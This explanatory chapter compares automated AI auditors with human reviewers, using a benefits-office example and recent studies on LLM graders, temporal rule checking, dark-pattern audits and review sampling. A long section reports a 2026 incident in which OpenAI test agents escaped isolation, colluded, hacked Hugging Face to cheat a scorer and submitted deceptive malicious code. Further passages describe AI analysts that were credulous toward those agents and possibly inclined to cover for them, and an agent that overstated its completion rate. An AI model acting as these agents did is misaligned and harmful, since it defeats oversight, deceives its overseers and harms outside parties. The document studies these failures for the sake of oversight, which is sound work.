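People who only read the file have the same problem. If nobody had scanned the employer's letter in claim B-20817, an auditor and a second caseworker would both see a payslip over the income limit and a refusal that follows from it. Unlike the auditor, the caseworker could ring the employer, but only if the caseload left time for calls. An auditor can still help by flagging hints, such as a February payslip well above January's, for someone to investigate.

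### Code that passes its tests

Sometimes the auditor has all the evidence, but its standard leaves something out. In software projects, for example, automated tests check whether a program does what it should. A human *maintainer* then decides whether to add a proposed change to the project.

In March 2026, METR published a study in which maintainers reviewed AI-written code changes that had passed a benchmark's automated tests. METR estimated that the maintainers would have rejected about half of these changes, even after allowing for inconsistency in their decisions. Poor code quality was one of the reasons. The changes came from models of 2024 and 2025, so newer models may do better, but automated tests will still miss faults that nobody thought to test for.

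The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, has reported an incident in which a human maintainer refused malicious code. The case shows that a person with real power to refuse can stop harm before it happens. It doesn't show how often maintainers do so, because malicious code that they accept without noticing may never be reported. It also isn't evidence that an automated auditor would have accepted the code. To compare human and automated reviewers, researchers would have to give both the same mixture of harmless and malicious changes.

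### Rules that span many steps

Many rules concern the order of events. The benefits office might have a rule that, after asking a claimant for a missing document, it may not refuse the claim until the document arrives or 28 days have passed. No single log entry looks wrong, so an auditor has to find the request, keep track of it through dozens of entries about phone calls and changes of address, and notice a refusal that comes too early.

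In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) tested language models on this kind of rule. They generated artificial logs in which each step described an object and an animal, such as a red oval and a deer. The task was to determine whether a log contained one particular event followed at some later point by another. Half of the logs satisfied the rule, so guessing would score 50%.

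Smaller models began to fail when the two events were about ten steps apart, and at longer distances they did little better than guessing. The most capable models handled this simple rule at distances of up to 1,000 steps, but when the rule combined several conditions, they too became less accurate as the distance grew. They also did worse when they had to check more of these complex rules at once, or when each step described more objects.

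The models mainly struggled to keep track of the sequence of events. In another experiment, Alamdari and colleagues had models audit the logs of AI agents that delivered packages, cooked meals and did science experiments in simulated worlds. They also gave some of the auditing models a correct list of the relevant facts at every step. This didn't reliably improve the results, so failing to recognise individual events can't have been the models' only problem.

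The researchers' solution is to have a language model label the events and an ordinary program apply the rule. After each event, the program works out what the rule still requires. At the benefits office, this would work as follows:

1. On 2 April, the model labels a log entry "document requested". The program now holds the requirement "no refusal before the document arrives or 30 April".
2. The next 40 entries have no bearing on the rule, so the requirement stays as it is.
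3. On 20 April, the model labels an entry "claim refused". The program reports a violation and points to both entries.

With this arrangement, even small models did better than much larger ones that judged the logs without such a program. The correct answers for the test came from the same kind of program, given perfect labels. That is fair if the program expresses the rule correctly, but a mistake in translating the rule would not have shown up in the results. The models in the tests with artificial logs also had no tools, and an auditor that can write and run code might build a suitable program itself.

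The method needs precise rules. A program can check that the office waited 28 days, but somebody has to decide how long "a reasonable time" is before the program can check that the office waited that long.

### Evidence scattered over several pages

In *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits*, Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand (2026) had an AI agent inspect the websites of data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information. California's privacy law gives people the right to request the data these companies hold on them. The agent checked whether the sites discouraged such requests with *dark patterns*, designs that mislead or obstruct users.

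The agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5, followed the request process on each site up to submitting the form. Sun and colleagues compared its findings with human annotations of 100 sites. Overall, 87% of its judgements were correct, but the share of dark patterns it caught varied widely by type.

| Dark pattern | Catch rate | Share of reports that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| A distracting element draws attention from the one the user needs | 100% | 84% |
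| Unnecessary extra steps | 91% | 95% |
| Pages that contradict each other | 71% | 96% |
| Instructions spread over a maze of pages | 73% | 62% |
| Hidden information | 40.5% | 85% |

The agent did best when the evidence was on one screen. Information might be hidden by disguising a link, by showing a section only after the user clicks on a heading, or by leaving a way of making requests off a page called "California Privacy Rights" and describing it elsewhere on the site. A user would notice that omission only after seeing the other page. Sun and colleagues suspect that the agent also lost details from earlier pages as its record of the visit grew longer.

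The agent missed 60% of cases, but when it correctly identified hidden information, its explanation was sound 94% of the time. Someone who read only its reports would overrate it, because they would see well-argued explanations and no sign of the cases it missed.

The agent also overstated how often it had completed the process, reporting 95% of the sites when further checks found 87%. On another 356 sites, it reported 89% and the checks found 79%. The catch rates in the table cover only completed visits. If the unfinished sites hid information as often as the others, the agent found about 35% of all cases of hidden information, not 40.5%.

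The sites the agent couldn't finish could be worse than the others. Some visits failed because of software crashes or security checks against bots. In others, the agent couldn't find the request form, possibly because of a dark pattern. Sun and colleagues counted these as failed visits because the agent couldn't tell whether the site or its own search was to blame. A benefits office should have a person look at any file its auditor couldn't finish reading, because the same file may well have confused the adviser too.

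The human annotations weren't a perfect standard either. After studying the same definitions, two annotators independently judged 20 sites. Their agreement was 0.52, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means complete agreement. After they discussed their differences, it was 0.74 on another 20 sites. Adding worked examples to the agent's instructions similarly raised its accuracy from 64% to 84%, but some of the examples came from the 100 sites used to measure accuracy, so the improvement might be smaller on new sites.

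### Yielding to an opinion

An auditor that finds an error may withdraw the finding when somebody disagrees. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (Wang, 2026) tested whether language models change a professional judgement when a person objects without offering new evidence.

Each model played a senior associate at an accounting firm and estimated how much money a fictional manufacturer should set aside for future losses. In one case, the company had set aside $850,000 for customers who might not pay, while the audit team expected $1.9–2 million. After giving its estimate, the model received a message objecting that the figure was too high or too low and asking it to reconsider. The objection came from the partner in charge of the audit, a colleague of equal rank, a reviewer from another firm or the company's chief financial officer (CFO). The comparison was a neutral message that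 only asked the model to confirm or revise its answer.

Wang tested 12 model settings, some of which were the same model with different amounts of reasoning. Compared with the neutral message, the partner's objection significantly changed the average estimate in nine settings. The colleague's and the outside reviewer's objections each did so in seven.

The CFO had much less influence when pushing towards the company's own figure. The GPT-6 models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never lowered their estimates in response. Claude Haiku 5.5 did so in about a third of trials, and Alibaba's Qwen in about a quarter. Most models therefore resisted the person with an interest in the result but gave way to people without one, even though nobody offered evidence.

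The size of the change also varied between models. After subtracting any change that followed the neutral message, the partner's objection moved GPT-6 Astra's estimate by about 1% of the gap between the company's figure and the audit team's. It moved the estimate from one setting of Google's Gemma by 67% of the gap. When the GPT-6 models and Opus changed their estimates, they almost always moved only towards the more cautious figure, while most of the others moved in whichever direction the person pushed.

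In some trials, the partner also hinted at a promotion, or the CFO hinted at a job with the company. Models changed their estimates less after these hints, and many called the CFO's hint a threat to their independence. The hints may not fully explain the smaller changes, because they came with praise for the model's work, and adding an irrelevant sentence about a meeting also made the models less likely to yield.

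The experiment had no correct estimates to compare the judgements with, so it can't show whether the changes made them better or worse. It also had no human participants. In older studies, human auditors gave in to pressure from superiors and, within limits, from clients, but peers had no significant effect on their willingness to sign off on a wrong figure. If those results still hold, an AI auditor could be harder than a human for clients to influence, but easier for colleagues.

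A change of this kind is hard to spot afterwards because models that revised their estimates usually justified the new figure from the case documents and didn't mention the person who had objected. Suppose the benefits office's auditor flags claim B-20817 and the caseworker replies, "I've checked this and the refusal is right." If the auditor then finds reasons to agree, the record appears to contain two independent judgements in favour of the refusal, even though both came from the caseworker's opinion.

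Wang suggests telling the model to treat an objection without evidence as a request for evidence, but hasn't tested whether this works. The office still needs an auditor that can revise its findings. When Wang gave the models documents that supported the company's explanation, most of them rightly moved towards the company's figure. It is safer to save the auditor's first finding before anyone can reply to it, and to record every objection alongside any later change.

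### When checkers make the same mistakes

*Shared errors* are mistakes that two checkers tend to make on the same cases, so the second checker adds less than it seems to. If the benefits office's adviser and auditor both count back pay as income, the auditor will approve every refusal caused by this mistake. The two may share the mistake even if they come from different companies.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models give the same wrong answer, using the results of 71 models on about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random picks from the three wrong answers would have matched 33% of the time.

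That comparison makes the models look more alike than they are, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. People also tend to choose the same wrong answer to a trick question. But a second checker is supposed to catch tempting wrong answers, so the overlap matters whatever its cause.

Shared errors distort the results when one model grades another. If both models give the same wrong answer to a question, the grader marks it as correct. Kim and colleagues found that graders overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially ones from the same company. The graders also underestimated stronger models, because a grader that has the wrong answer marks the right one as incorrect.

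Earlier research found that language models tend to rate their own output too highly, a bias called *self-preference*. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that graders also favour other models that make mistakes similar to their own, so using a different model as the grader may not remove the bias. One of Alibaba's Qwen models judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct, but only 67% of those from one of Meta's Llama models. On a multiple-choice version of the test with known answers, the Llama model did better, scoring 51% against the smaller Qwen model's 41%.

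Even after accounting for differences in accuracy, Goel and colleagues found that all nine graders they tested favoured models similar to themselves. They also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. The models they tested date from 2024 or earlier, but newer ones show the same problem.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better response in 400 pairs where the right choice was known. Each model was right 91–93% of the time. If their mistakes had been unrelated, a majority vote of the three would have been right about 98% of the time, but it was right 93.3% of the time, hardly better than a single model. This was because the models often made the same mistakes, even though they came from different companies. They erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their mistakes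 had been unrelated.

Weaker models made more varied mistakes. Hossain and colleagues created ten judges by giving five small models two sets of instructions each, and together these provided about as much statistical information as 3.5 independent judges. Their mistakes had little in common with those of the most capable models, so adding some of them to a panel of capable models made its votes more independent. But this didn't make up for the weaker models' extra mistakes. On the same 400 pairs, a mixed panel of 11 models was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than the three capable models from different companies.

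Using another kind of AI system may not help either. *Decision models* are an alternative to language models for scoring work against written criteria. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a decision model called Jev. Possible explanations include overly literal reading, similar training, and conventions that human graders follow but never wrote down. Unwritten conventions would affect any checker that had only the written criteria.

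Human reviewers don't always check an AI's judgement independently. In the heart-sound trial, participants abandoned correct answers after seeing the AI's wrong recommendation. A caseworker who decides a claim without seeing the recommendation is less likely to be misled in this way, but may still make the same mistakes as the adviser if the office's training manual explains the back-pay rule badly.

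### Flaws that experts missed

Human reviewers also overlook problems that an automated auditor finds. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used BenchGuard, the structured auditor from the previous section, to check two sets of scientific tasks. BenchGuard looked for contradictions between each task's instruction, its reference solution and the program that graded the answers.

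Nine subject experts had helped to validate ScienceAgentBench, but BenchGuard still found 12 defects that the benchmark's creators later confirmed. In one task, the instruction named one file of heart recordings, but the reference solution used another. Someone could check the instruction and the solution separately and find nothing wrong with either.

The second set, BIXBench, allowed a fairer comparison because experts had already reviewed 50 of its tasks and corrected 24 issues. Tu and colleagues ran BenchGuard with five different language models. The best model found 13 of the 24 issues, and the five together found 20. All five also reported a problem that the experts had missed. One task was to find all the genes that met a certain condition, but the reference solution silently left out two of the samples.

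The experts probably missed this because the solution's author had a scientific reason for leaving out the samples. People who know what a text is supposed to mean easily overlook what is missing from it. At the benefits office, the manager who wrote the standard refusal letter may not notice that it never explains the term "countable income". An auditor that compares the letter with a written list of terms to explain doesn't have the manager's background knowledge to fill in the missing explanation.

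Using several models helped, but their misses overlapped here too. Together, the five models overlooked four of the 24 issues. Given how many issues each model found individually, they would have overlooked about one if their misses had been unrelated. Some issues are harder to find than others, which may account for part of the overlap.

The five models also produced 383 reports on the 50 tasks, many of them duplicates. Of the 272 that didn't match an expert correction, Tu and colleagues considered 24 to be strong signs of an inconsistency, and these came down to five distinct problems. Checking them took a person less than an hour, and the audit cost under $15. That time and money are well spent on a set of tasks that many researchers will use, but an office that sorted reports at the same rate for 10,000 claims a month would need about 200 hours.

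A comparison from medical publishing favours the models even more strongly. In a 2026 preprint on medRxiv, a site where medical researchers share papers before peer review, the best model found 96% of the flaws planted in medical manuscripts. Human reviewers in a 2008 study found 27%. But nobody had told those reviewers to list every flaw, and a reviewer who finds two serious mistakes may reasonably recommend rejection and stop. The gap may be too wide for the instructions to explain fully, but only a trial that gave people and models the same manuscripts and task could settle this.

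The test also suits a model because the evidence of a planted flaw is always in the manuscript itself. If a researcher invented patients and reported them consistently, neither a model nor a human reviewer could discover the fraud from the text alone, but a hospital could by checking its records.

### Sorting the tasks

These results suggest asking, for any check, whether someone can write the standard down precisely and whether the evidence is in the file. The table applies both questions to the benefits office.

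| Standard | Evidence | Example | Better placed to catch an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written down | In the file | The adviser counted back pay as income, although the employer's letter is on page 13 | An automated auditor |
| Written down | Outside the file | The adviser counted back pay as income, and nobody scanned the letter | A person who can ring the employer |
| Hard to write down | In the file | The refusal letter mentions every required point, but the claimant won't understand it | A person, perhaps with comments from an auditor |
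| Hard to write down | Outside the file | The claimant missed an interview and may have had a good reason | A person who can talk to the claimant |

The first row probably covers most of the office's checks, but an automated auditor won't catch everything in it. To check rules about the order of events, the office needs a program that tracks events. To find evidence scattered over several pages, it needs an auditor that is required to open every page. It also needs people to decide a sample of claims independently, in case the adviser and the auditor misread the same rule.

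The office can move some tasks into the first row by scanning every letter, or by adding worked examples to a vague rule, as Sun and colleagues did for their agent. But lawmakers sometimes leave a standard open on purpose. If the office replaced "a good reason" with a list of ten accepted reasons, an auditor could check every decision against the list, but a claimant whose reason nobody had thought of would lose the benefit.

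## How AI analysts were used to investigate the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents that it meant to keep apart. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could cheat it. OpenAI then let three outside researchers study what the agents had done: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit.

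The researchers had far more material than they could read, so they gave most of the reading to other AI agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the process, including the mistakes. Nobody knew the right answers in advance, whereas the tests of automated auditors described earlier mostly used cases that people had already labelled.

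### More than three people could read

The researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, in three visits between 29 July and 16 August. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning, and over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other. Many transcripts were several million tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models process).

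If the average transcript had only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, someone reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read one and more than 30 years of full-time work to read them all. Three people working twelve hours a day for six days could have read about four.

The AI analysts were copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and they used about $400,000 in free credits from the company. They wrote well over 1,000 pages of analysis, which was itself too much for the researchers to check properly.

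### How the researchers delegated the reading

The most systematic part of the work was a series of searches that Wijk and colleagues call sweeps. Each one went roughly as follows:

1. The researchers chose a behaviour to look for, such as an agent trying to warn a human.
2. An AI analyst went through every transcript in sections and listed the entries that showed the behaviour.
3. It explained each entry, rated its importance from 1 to 5 and gave a reason for the rating.
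4. Another AI analyst read the top-rated entries and a random sample of the rest, looked up their context and wrote a report.
5. The researchers read the report and opened some of the entries themselves.

The researchers ran twelve sweeps over the full set of transcripts. The fifth step was the bottleneck. They didn't have time to read and use much of the final analysis for three of the sweeps, which covered large joint projects, team structures and the evasion of security checks.

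The researchers read many of the messages and parts of many transcripts, and tried to check the most important claims by hand. But an AI analyst had usually chosen the parts they read, so these checks couldn't reveal what it had left out. The researchers also read some random sections, though these can have covered only a tiny share of the material.

Checking even a single claim could be slow. Most messages made little sense without the surrounding events, and a claim about why an agent joined the attack may depend on hours of earlier activity, unlike a quote from a payslip. The agents had also developed their own jargon. Wijk says in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* that code words such as "ResetNexus" often confused the AI analysts too. The analysts' reports were long and hard to follow, and often failed to highlight the most important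 findings.

Delegating work to AI analysts went better when the researchers could check the results against known answers. The transcripts didn't show when each action took place, so an AI analyst wrote a program to estimate the times from moments when an agent had looked up the date. The researchers tested the program by hiding about 139,000 known times, one at a time, and having it estimate each one. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time, and 99.8% were within five minutes. OpenAI also supplied exact times for 20 actions, and the estimates matched them well. Where known times were sparse, an estimate could still be hours off, but the researchers knew which estimates to treat with caution. They had no comparable test for the AI analysts' accounts of what the agents were trying to do.

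### Mistakes that went unnoticed

One AI analyst left a large amount of data out of an early chart. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. The researchers noticed these errors only after some time, and they expect that others remain in their findings.

False alarms were easier to deal with than missed cases. The sweep for agents that considered alerting a human returned ten hits, and although only three to six were real, a person can read all ten. Missed cases are harder to count, but the researchers later found several that another sweep had missed.

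Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, wrote on X that the AI analysts' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". The AI analysts were about as capable as the agents they were studying, but each could read only a tiny part of the data, and they struggled to combine the parts into an accurate account.

### Taking the agents' side

The AI analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description, and the AI analyst's summary didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the researchers had a second AI analyst review the case, it suggested that the first might have *overstated* the problem, partly because the agent had obtained approval from the message board. The board consisted of the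 other agents in the plot.

The second opinion made the finding worse, which is a risk when checkers make the same errors. A likely cause is that an agent's transcript contains a justification for almost every step, so anyone who reads it at length gets little besides the agent's own account.

The example doesn't show how often this happened, but Wijk told The Indian Express that the main problem with the AI analysis was that it was "very credulous". A consistent bias would remain across 1,300 transcripts, while random mistakes might partly cancel out. Wijk and colleagues warn that their report may therefore describe the agents' reasoning and deception too charitably, or exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the agents were.

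### An analyst that took part in the attack

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of it, and the rest were copies of an unreleased OpenAI model. The researchers worried that reading about agents that helped each other could encourage the AI analysts to cover for those agents.

The team didn't notice the model lying, but they are not confident that they would have. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra likewise says that the team doesn't believe the model deceived them but has no way to confirm it. Seeding errors, such as planted examples of misconduct, would have let the team measure how often the model missed them through carelessness. This would have offered less protection against a deceptive analyst, which could report the planted examples and leave out real ones if it could tell them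 apart.

### Would people have done better?

Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the AI analysts' errors and written more useful reports. Better instructions helped the AI analysts somewhat but didn't solve the problem. Wijk and colleagues also say that an investigation like this wouldn't have been feasible in six days without AI.

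They formed their view of human researchers after spending days correcting AI output, and did not test it with a comparison. The view is plausible for errors such as treating the conspirators' approval as an excuse. But "enough time" would have meant decades of reading, and people would have got tired and made mistakes of their own. The realistic alternative was to read a handful of transcripts closely. That might have been enough to understand how a typical agent reasoned, but would probably have missed the few agents that considered alerting a human.

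*How good are slop-vestigators?* provides some evidence of how much AI analysts miss. It gave models the logs of a later incident and compared their reports with one by human investigators. The best model scored about 51% on average, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.6%.

People who delegate their reading may also ask fewer questions. Sloan, in *digital pantograph*, argues that a language model asked about a pile of documents returns answers, while someone who reads them also comes away with new questions. The investigation only partly supports this. When the researchers told an AI analyst to look for anything interesting, it found some conflicts between agents that they hadn't asked about, but many of its other claims were wrong.

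### Testing whether records were missing

An accurate summary of the transcripts could still mislead if important transcripts were missing. On the first two visits, the researchers had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the attack. To check how much these covered, the researchers drew 100 random messages from the board and had an AI analyst search the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the AI analyst found the writers of only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

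OpenAI then invited the researchers back and gave them about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time the selection rule was simpler and took in any agent from the test whose transcript mentioned the message board. The researchers traced another 100 random messages:

| Result | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the action that produced the message | 93 |
| Found the likely agent but not the exact action | 6 |
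| Found neither | 1 |

Wijk and colleagues conclude that they had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity, but that these transcripts covered only a bit over 90% of the activity itself, because some had gaps or ended early. With a sample of 100, the second figure could be off by several points by chance, but a sample result of 93% could not be due to chance if the true figure were 30%.

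This task suits an AI analyst because anyone can check a match by opening the transcript at that point. It also changed the outcome of the investigation. According to Greenblatt, the researchers did not learn how the agents had divided up their work until the third visit, when they had the fuller set.

The test can't detect agents that never posted on the board. Some agents also communicated elsewhere, though the researchers think this made up a small minority of the traffic. About 7% of the transcripts contained some false entries, and even the tamper-evident records described earlier would have preserved these as if they were true.

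### OpenAI's control over the investigation

OpenAI chose the period the researchers could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data they saw came from the last week of that period. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The questions covered what the agents did and why, but not how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether its planned fixes were adequate. The researchers could study the transcripts only in OpenAI's offices. They couldn't run the unreleased model behind most of the attack, and OpenAI said it had closed that model to its own researchers too.

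METR had asked for a broader investigation before this one began. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wanted outsiders to trace misbehaviour back to specific training runs and judge whether a company's remedies would work. METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months, and that a narrower inquiry could establish basic facts sooner.

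Buck Shlegeris, who runs Greenblatt's organisation, Redwood, told The Indian Express that the investigation covered only a small part of what happened, and "arguably not even the most important parts". He considers the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's systems more important for judging how serious the incident was. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, rejected the idea that trade secrets justify limited access. She argued that outsiders can examine nuclear plants and aircraft, even though their makers also have secrets.

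OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, compared with over 100 in the private version, and commented on the drafts' structure and tone. The researchers say that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they say so in the text. They took no payment apart from the free credits. They also point out that OpenAI answered their questions, supplied more data when they asked and twice invited them back. They call the exercise an excellent precedent.

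In a footnote, the researchers admit that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redactions. They stand by their substantive claims. This is candid, and the statement about redactions offers some reassurance that the report fairly describes what they found. It doesn't answer Shlegeris, because the researchers had no findings to redact about events they weren't allowed to study. An investigator who needs the company's permission to come back also has a reason to be lenient, even if no one asks for it.

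In November 2026, OpenAI announced longer assessments by METR and three other organisations. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI still controls much of what the assessors can see and, in some cases, which employees they can talk to. The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo Research, one of the assessors, to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how any removal affects its conclusions.

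## Dividing the work between automated auditors and people

Researchers studying the Hugging Face incident had to let AI analysts choose most of what they read. The benefits office has more choice. Its caseworkers have so far reviewed every recommendation, but an automated auditor that checks all 10,000 claims would let them concentrate on the 860 it flags. Nobody would then read the other 9,140 claims, including 20 that are wrong.

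### Four arrangements

When people review everything, every wrong recommendation reaches a person, who may still miss it or lack the document that would reveal it.

When people review only the judgements that the auditor flags, the 20 unflagged errors take effect. The auditor may miss the same kind of error every month.

The office could also have people read a random sample of the unflagged claims. The sample could include any kind of error, but it would miss most individual errors. With a sample of 300, each unflagged claim has a 3.3% chance of selection, so about 19 of the 20 errors go unread in a typical month.

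Finally, people could decide all claims of certain kinds, whether or not the auditor flags them, and review only the flagged claims among the rest. They would not see erroneous claims of other kinds that the auditor failed to flag, or unflagged errors in claims of the reserved kinds that the software had misclassified.

For the last arrangement, suppose the office reserves claims in which the latest payslip is well above the previous one and no employer's letter explains the increase. Suppose 600 unflagged claims a month fit this description.

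| People review | Claims read | Hours at ten minutes each | Errors that can't reach a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 10,000 | 1,667 | None |
| Only flags | 860 | 143 | All 20 unflagged errors |
| Flags and a random 300 | 1,160 | 193 | None in principle, about 19 in a typical month |
| Flags and reserved kinds | 1,460 | 243 | Unflagged errors outside the reserved kinds |

Reviewing only the claims an automated auditor flags can leave fewer wrong decisions than reviewing every claim. The caseworkers from the earlier example, who catch 50% of errors and wrongly change 2% of correct recommendations, left 392 wrong decisions when they reviewed everything. If they review only the flagged claims, they miss 190 of the 380 real errors and wrongly change about ten of the 480 correct recommendations. The 20 unflagged errors bring the total to about 220 wrong decisions. Reviewing the other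 9,140 claims as well would correct ten more errors but introduce about 182 new ones.

The 2% may be too low for flagged claims, because a flag gives the caseworker a reason to doubt a correct recommendation. Caseworkers who accepted every flag would fix all 380 real errors but create 480 new ones, leaving 500 wrong decisions, more than with no review at all. If they caught half of the real errors, reviewing flags would do more harm than good once they accepted more than about 40% of the false alarms.

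Reviewing only flagged decisions also has a legal drawback in the EU. A refusal that nobody reads is probably a solely automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, so one of the article's exceptions would have to apply. Leaving every refusal to a person would avoid most of this problem, if the person really reviews each one.

### Choosing what to reserve

In a letter to the Singapore newspaper The Business Times, *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, suggests that banks decide when a person's judgement is needed by looking at the effect on the customer, the money at risk, whether the action can be reversed, and how uncertain it is. A rejected loan or a large transfer to a new recipient may deserve a person's judgement, while collecting documents may not.

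*Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail*, an opinion article by Matthew Arthurs in Insurance Thought Leadership, divides decisions into those a machine may make, those where it advises a named person, and those reserved for people. Arthurs would reserve decisions that involve values, set a precedent or have serious consequences. He would also increase review when the model or data changes or complaints rise.

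These criteria concern what is at stake, but the office also has to ask whether a person can do anything the auditor can't. Suppose that all 20 missed errors are among the 600 reserved claims, because nobody scanned the employers' letters. At their usual rates, caseworkers would correct ten of these errors and introduce about 12 new ones, so reserving the claims would make the results slightly worse. Reserving them helps if the caseworker rings the employer instead of just rereading the file.

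### What a clean sample shows

The office may not know that unscanned letters are the problem. Random sampling can reveal this, but slowly. Of the 9,140 claims, 20 are wrong, and a sample of 300 will include none of them about half the time.

If a share p of the unflagged claims is wrong, the chance that a sample of n claims contains none is about (1−p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the *rule of three*:

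Upper limit on the error rate after a clean sample ≈ 3/n

For 300 claims, the limit is 1%, so the office can be 95% confident that no more than about 91 of its unflagged claims are wrong. That is more than four times the true number, so a manager who reported "no errors found" would greatly overstate what the sample showed. Finding one wrong claim in the sample would suggest about 30 in total, but the true number could easily be over 100.

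To establish a limit of 0.2%, or 18 claims, the office would have to review a sample of 1,500 claims and find no errors, which would take 250 hours. It would rarely find none, because its true error rate is 0.22%, or about three errors in 1,500 claims on average. The office could also reach 1,500 by combining five monthly samples of 300, provided that the adviser, the auditor and the mix of claims stayed the same.

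The rule assumes that reviewers recognise every error in the sample. If they catch only half, a clean sample of 300 gives about as much assurance as a perfect review of 150, and the limit doubles to 2%, or about 183 claims. The office should therefore use the blind second decisions described earlier. If the usual caseworkers instead overrode whatever looked wrong, they would correct an average of one error every three months and create an average of six every month.

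Arthurs worries about insurers that review a shrinking share of decisions as volume grows. In his example, AI raises output from 1,000 decisions a week to 5,000, and the insurer cuts its review from 10% to 5%. The number of reviewed decisions still rises, from 100 to 250. If reviewers find no errors in either sample, the upper limit on the error rate falls from 3% to 1.2%, so the insurer knows more about its error rate than before. But the number of decisions that nobody reads rises from 900 to 4,750, and the lower percentage is a problem for the people in those cases.

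### When a person and an auditor both check every claim

A more expensive option is to have people review all 10,000 claims and run the auditor on them too. If the office corrects every error that either one notices, an error passes only when both miss it. That condition is hard to meet, because a caseworker can dismiss a correct flag. A second caseworker would have to settle disagreements, and the calculation assumes they do so correctly.

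Let p be the share of errors that the person misses, q the share that the auditor misses, and r the correlation between their misses. The correlation is zero if an error that one misses is no more likely than any other to escape the other, and positive if they tend to miss the same ones. The share that both miss is:

p·q + r·√(p(1−p)·q(1−q))

At the office, p is 50% and q is 5%:

- With r = 0, the share is 0.5 × 0.05 = 2.5%, so 10 of the 400 errors pass.
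- With r = 0.2, it is 0.025 + 0.2 × √(0.25 × 0.0475), or about 4.7%, so about 19 pass.

A correlation of 0.2 is close to the maximum possible here, even though it sounds weak. The auditor misses only 20 errors, so the auditor and the person can't both miss more than 20, and if the person missed all of those, the correlation would be about 0.23. At 0.2, the person catches only one or two of the 20, despite catching half of all errors, so their reading of the unflagged claims adds very little.

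The correlation can also be negative. If caseworkers phone employers while the auditor reads documents, the caseworkers may be especially good at catching errors the auditor misses, in which case fewer than ten will get through.

To estimate the correlation, the office could give the same seeded errors to both and count how many both miss. It would need many errors, because chance could easily hide the correlation in a small sample. Out of 100 errors, both would miss two or three on average if their misses were unrelated, and about five if the correlation were 0.2. Out of 1,000, the expected numbers are 25 and 47.

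### A simulation of US food benefits

In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, Chohlas-Wood (2026) compared ways of combining AI flags with human review in a setting much like the benefits office. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps low-income Americans buy food. From October 2027, a state has to pay part of the benefits itself if its payment error rate (overpayments and underpayments as a share of all benefits) is 6% or more.

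One way to lower it is to have an experienced member of staff check cases before payment. The simulation tested three ways of directing these checks:

- A statistical model ranks cases by their risk of error, and reviewers search the riskiest ones.
- A language model reads every file and flags specific discrepancies, such as wages that don't match a payslip. Reviewers check only the flags.
- Reviewers check all the flags, starting with the riskiest cases, and then search unflagged cases in order of risk.

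Chohlas-Wood applied AI flags and risk scores, separately and together, to federal records of real payment errors. Of the 48 mainland states and Washington, D.C., 27 started with error rates at or above the 6% target. AI flags alone brought 19 of them below the target, risk scores alone 25, and the combination 26.

Checking only flagged cases can leave too many errors. In Massachusetts, reviewers ran out of errors that the simulated AI could detect while the error rate was still too high. The AI can't detect a job that the applicant never mentioned, because the file contains no trace of it. A person who searches unflagged cases has a chance of finding such errors.

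The combination reached the target in only one more place than risk scores alone, so its main advantage is its lower cost. In the median state where both reached the target, reviewing by risk score alone cost about seven times as much.

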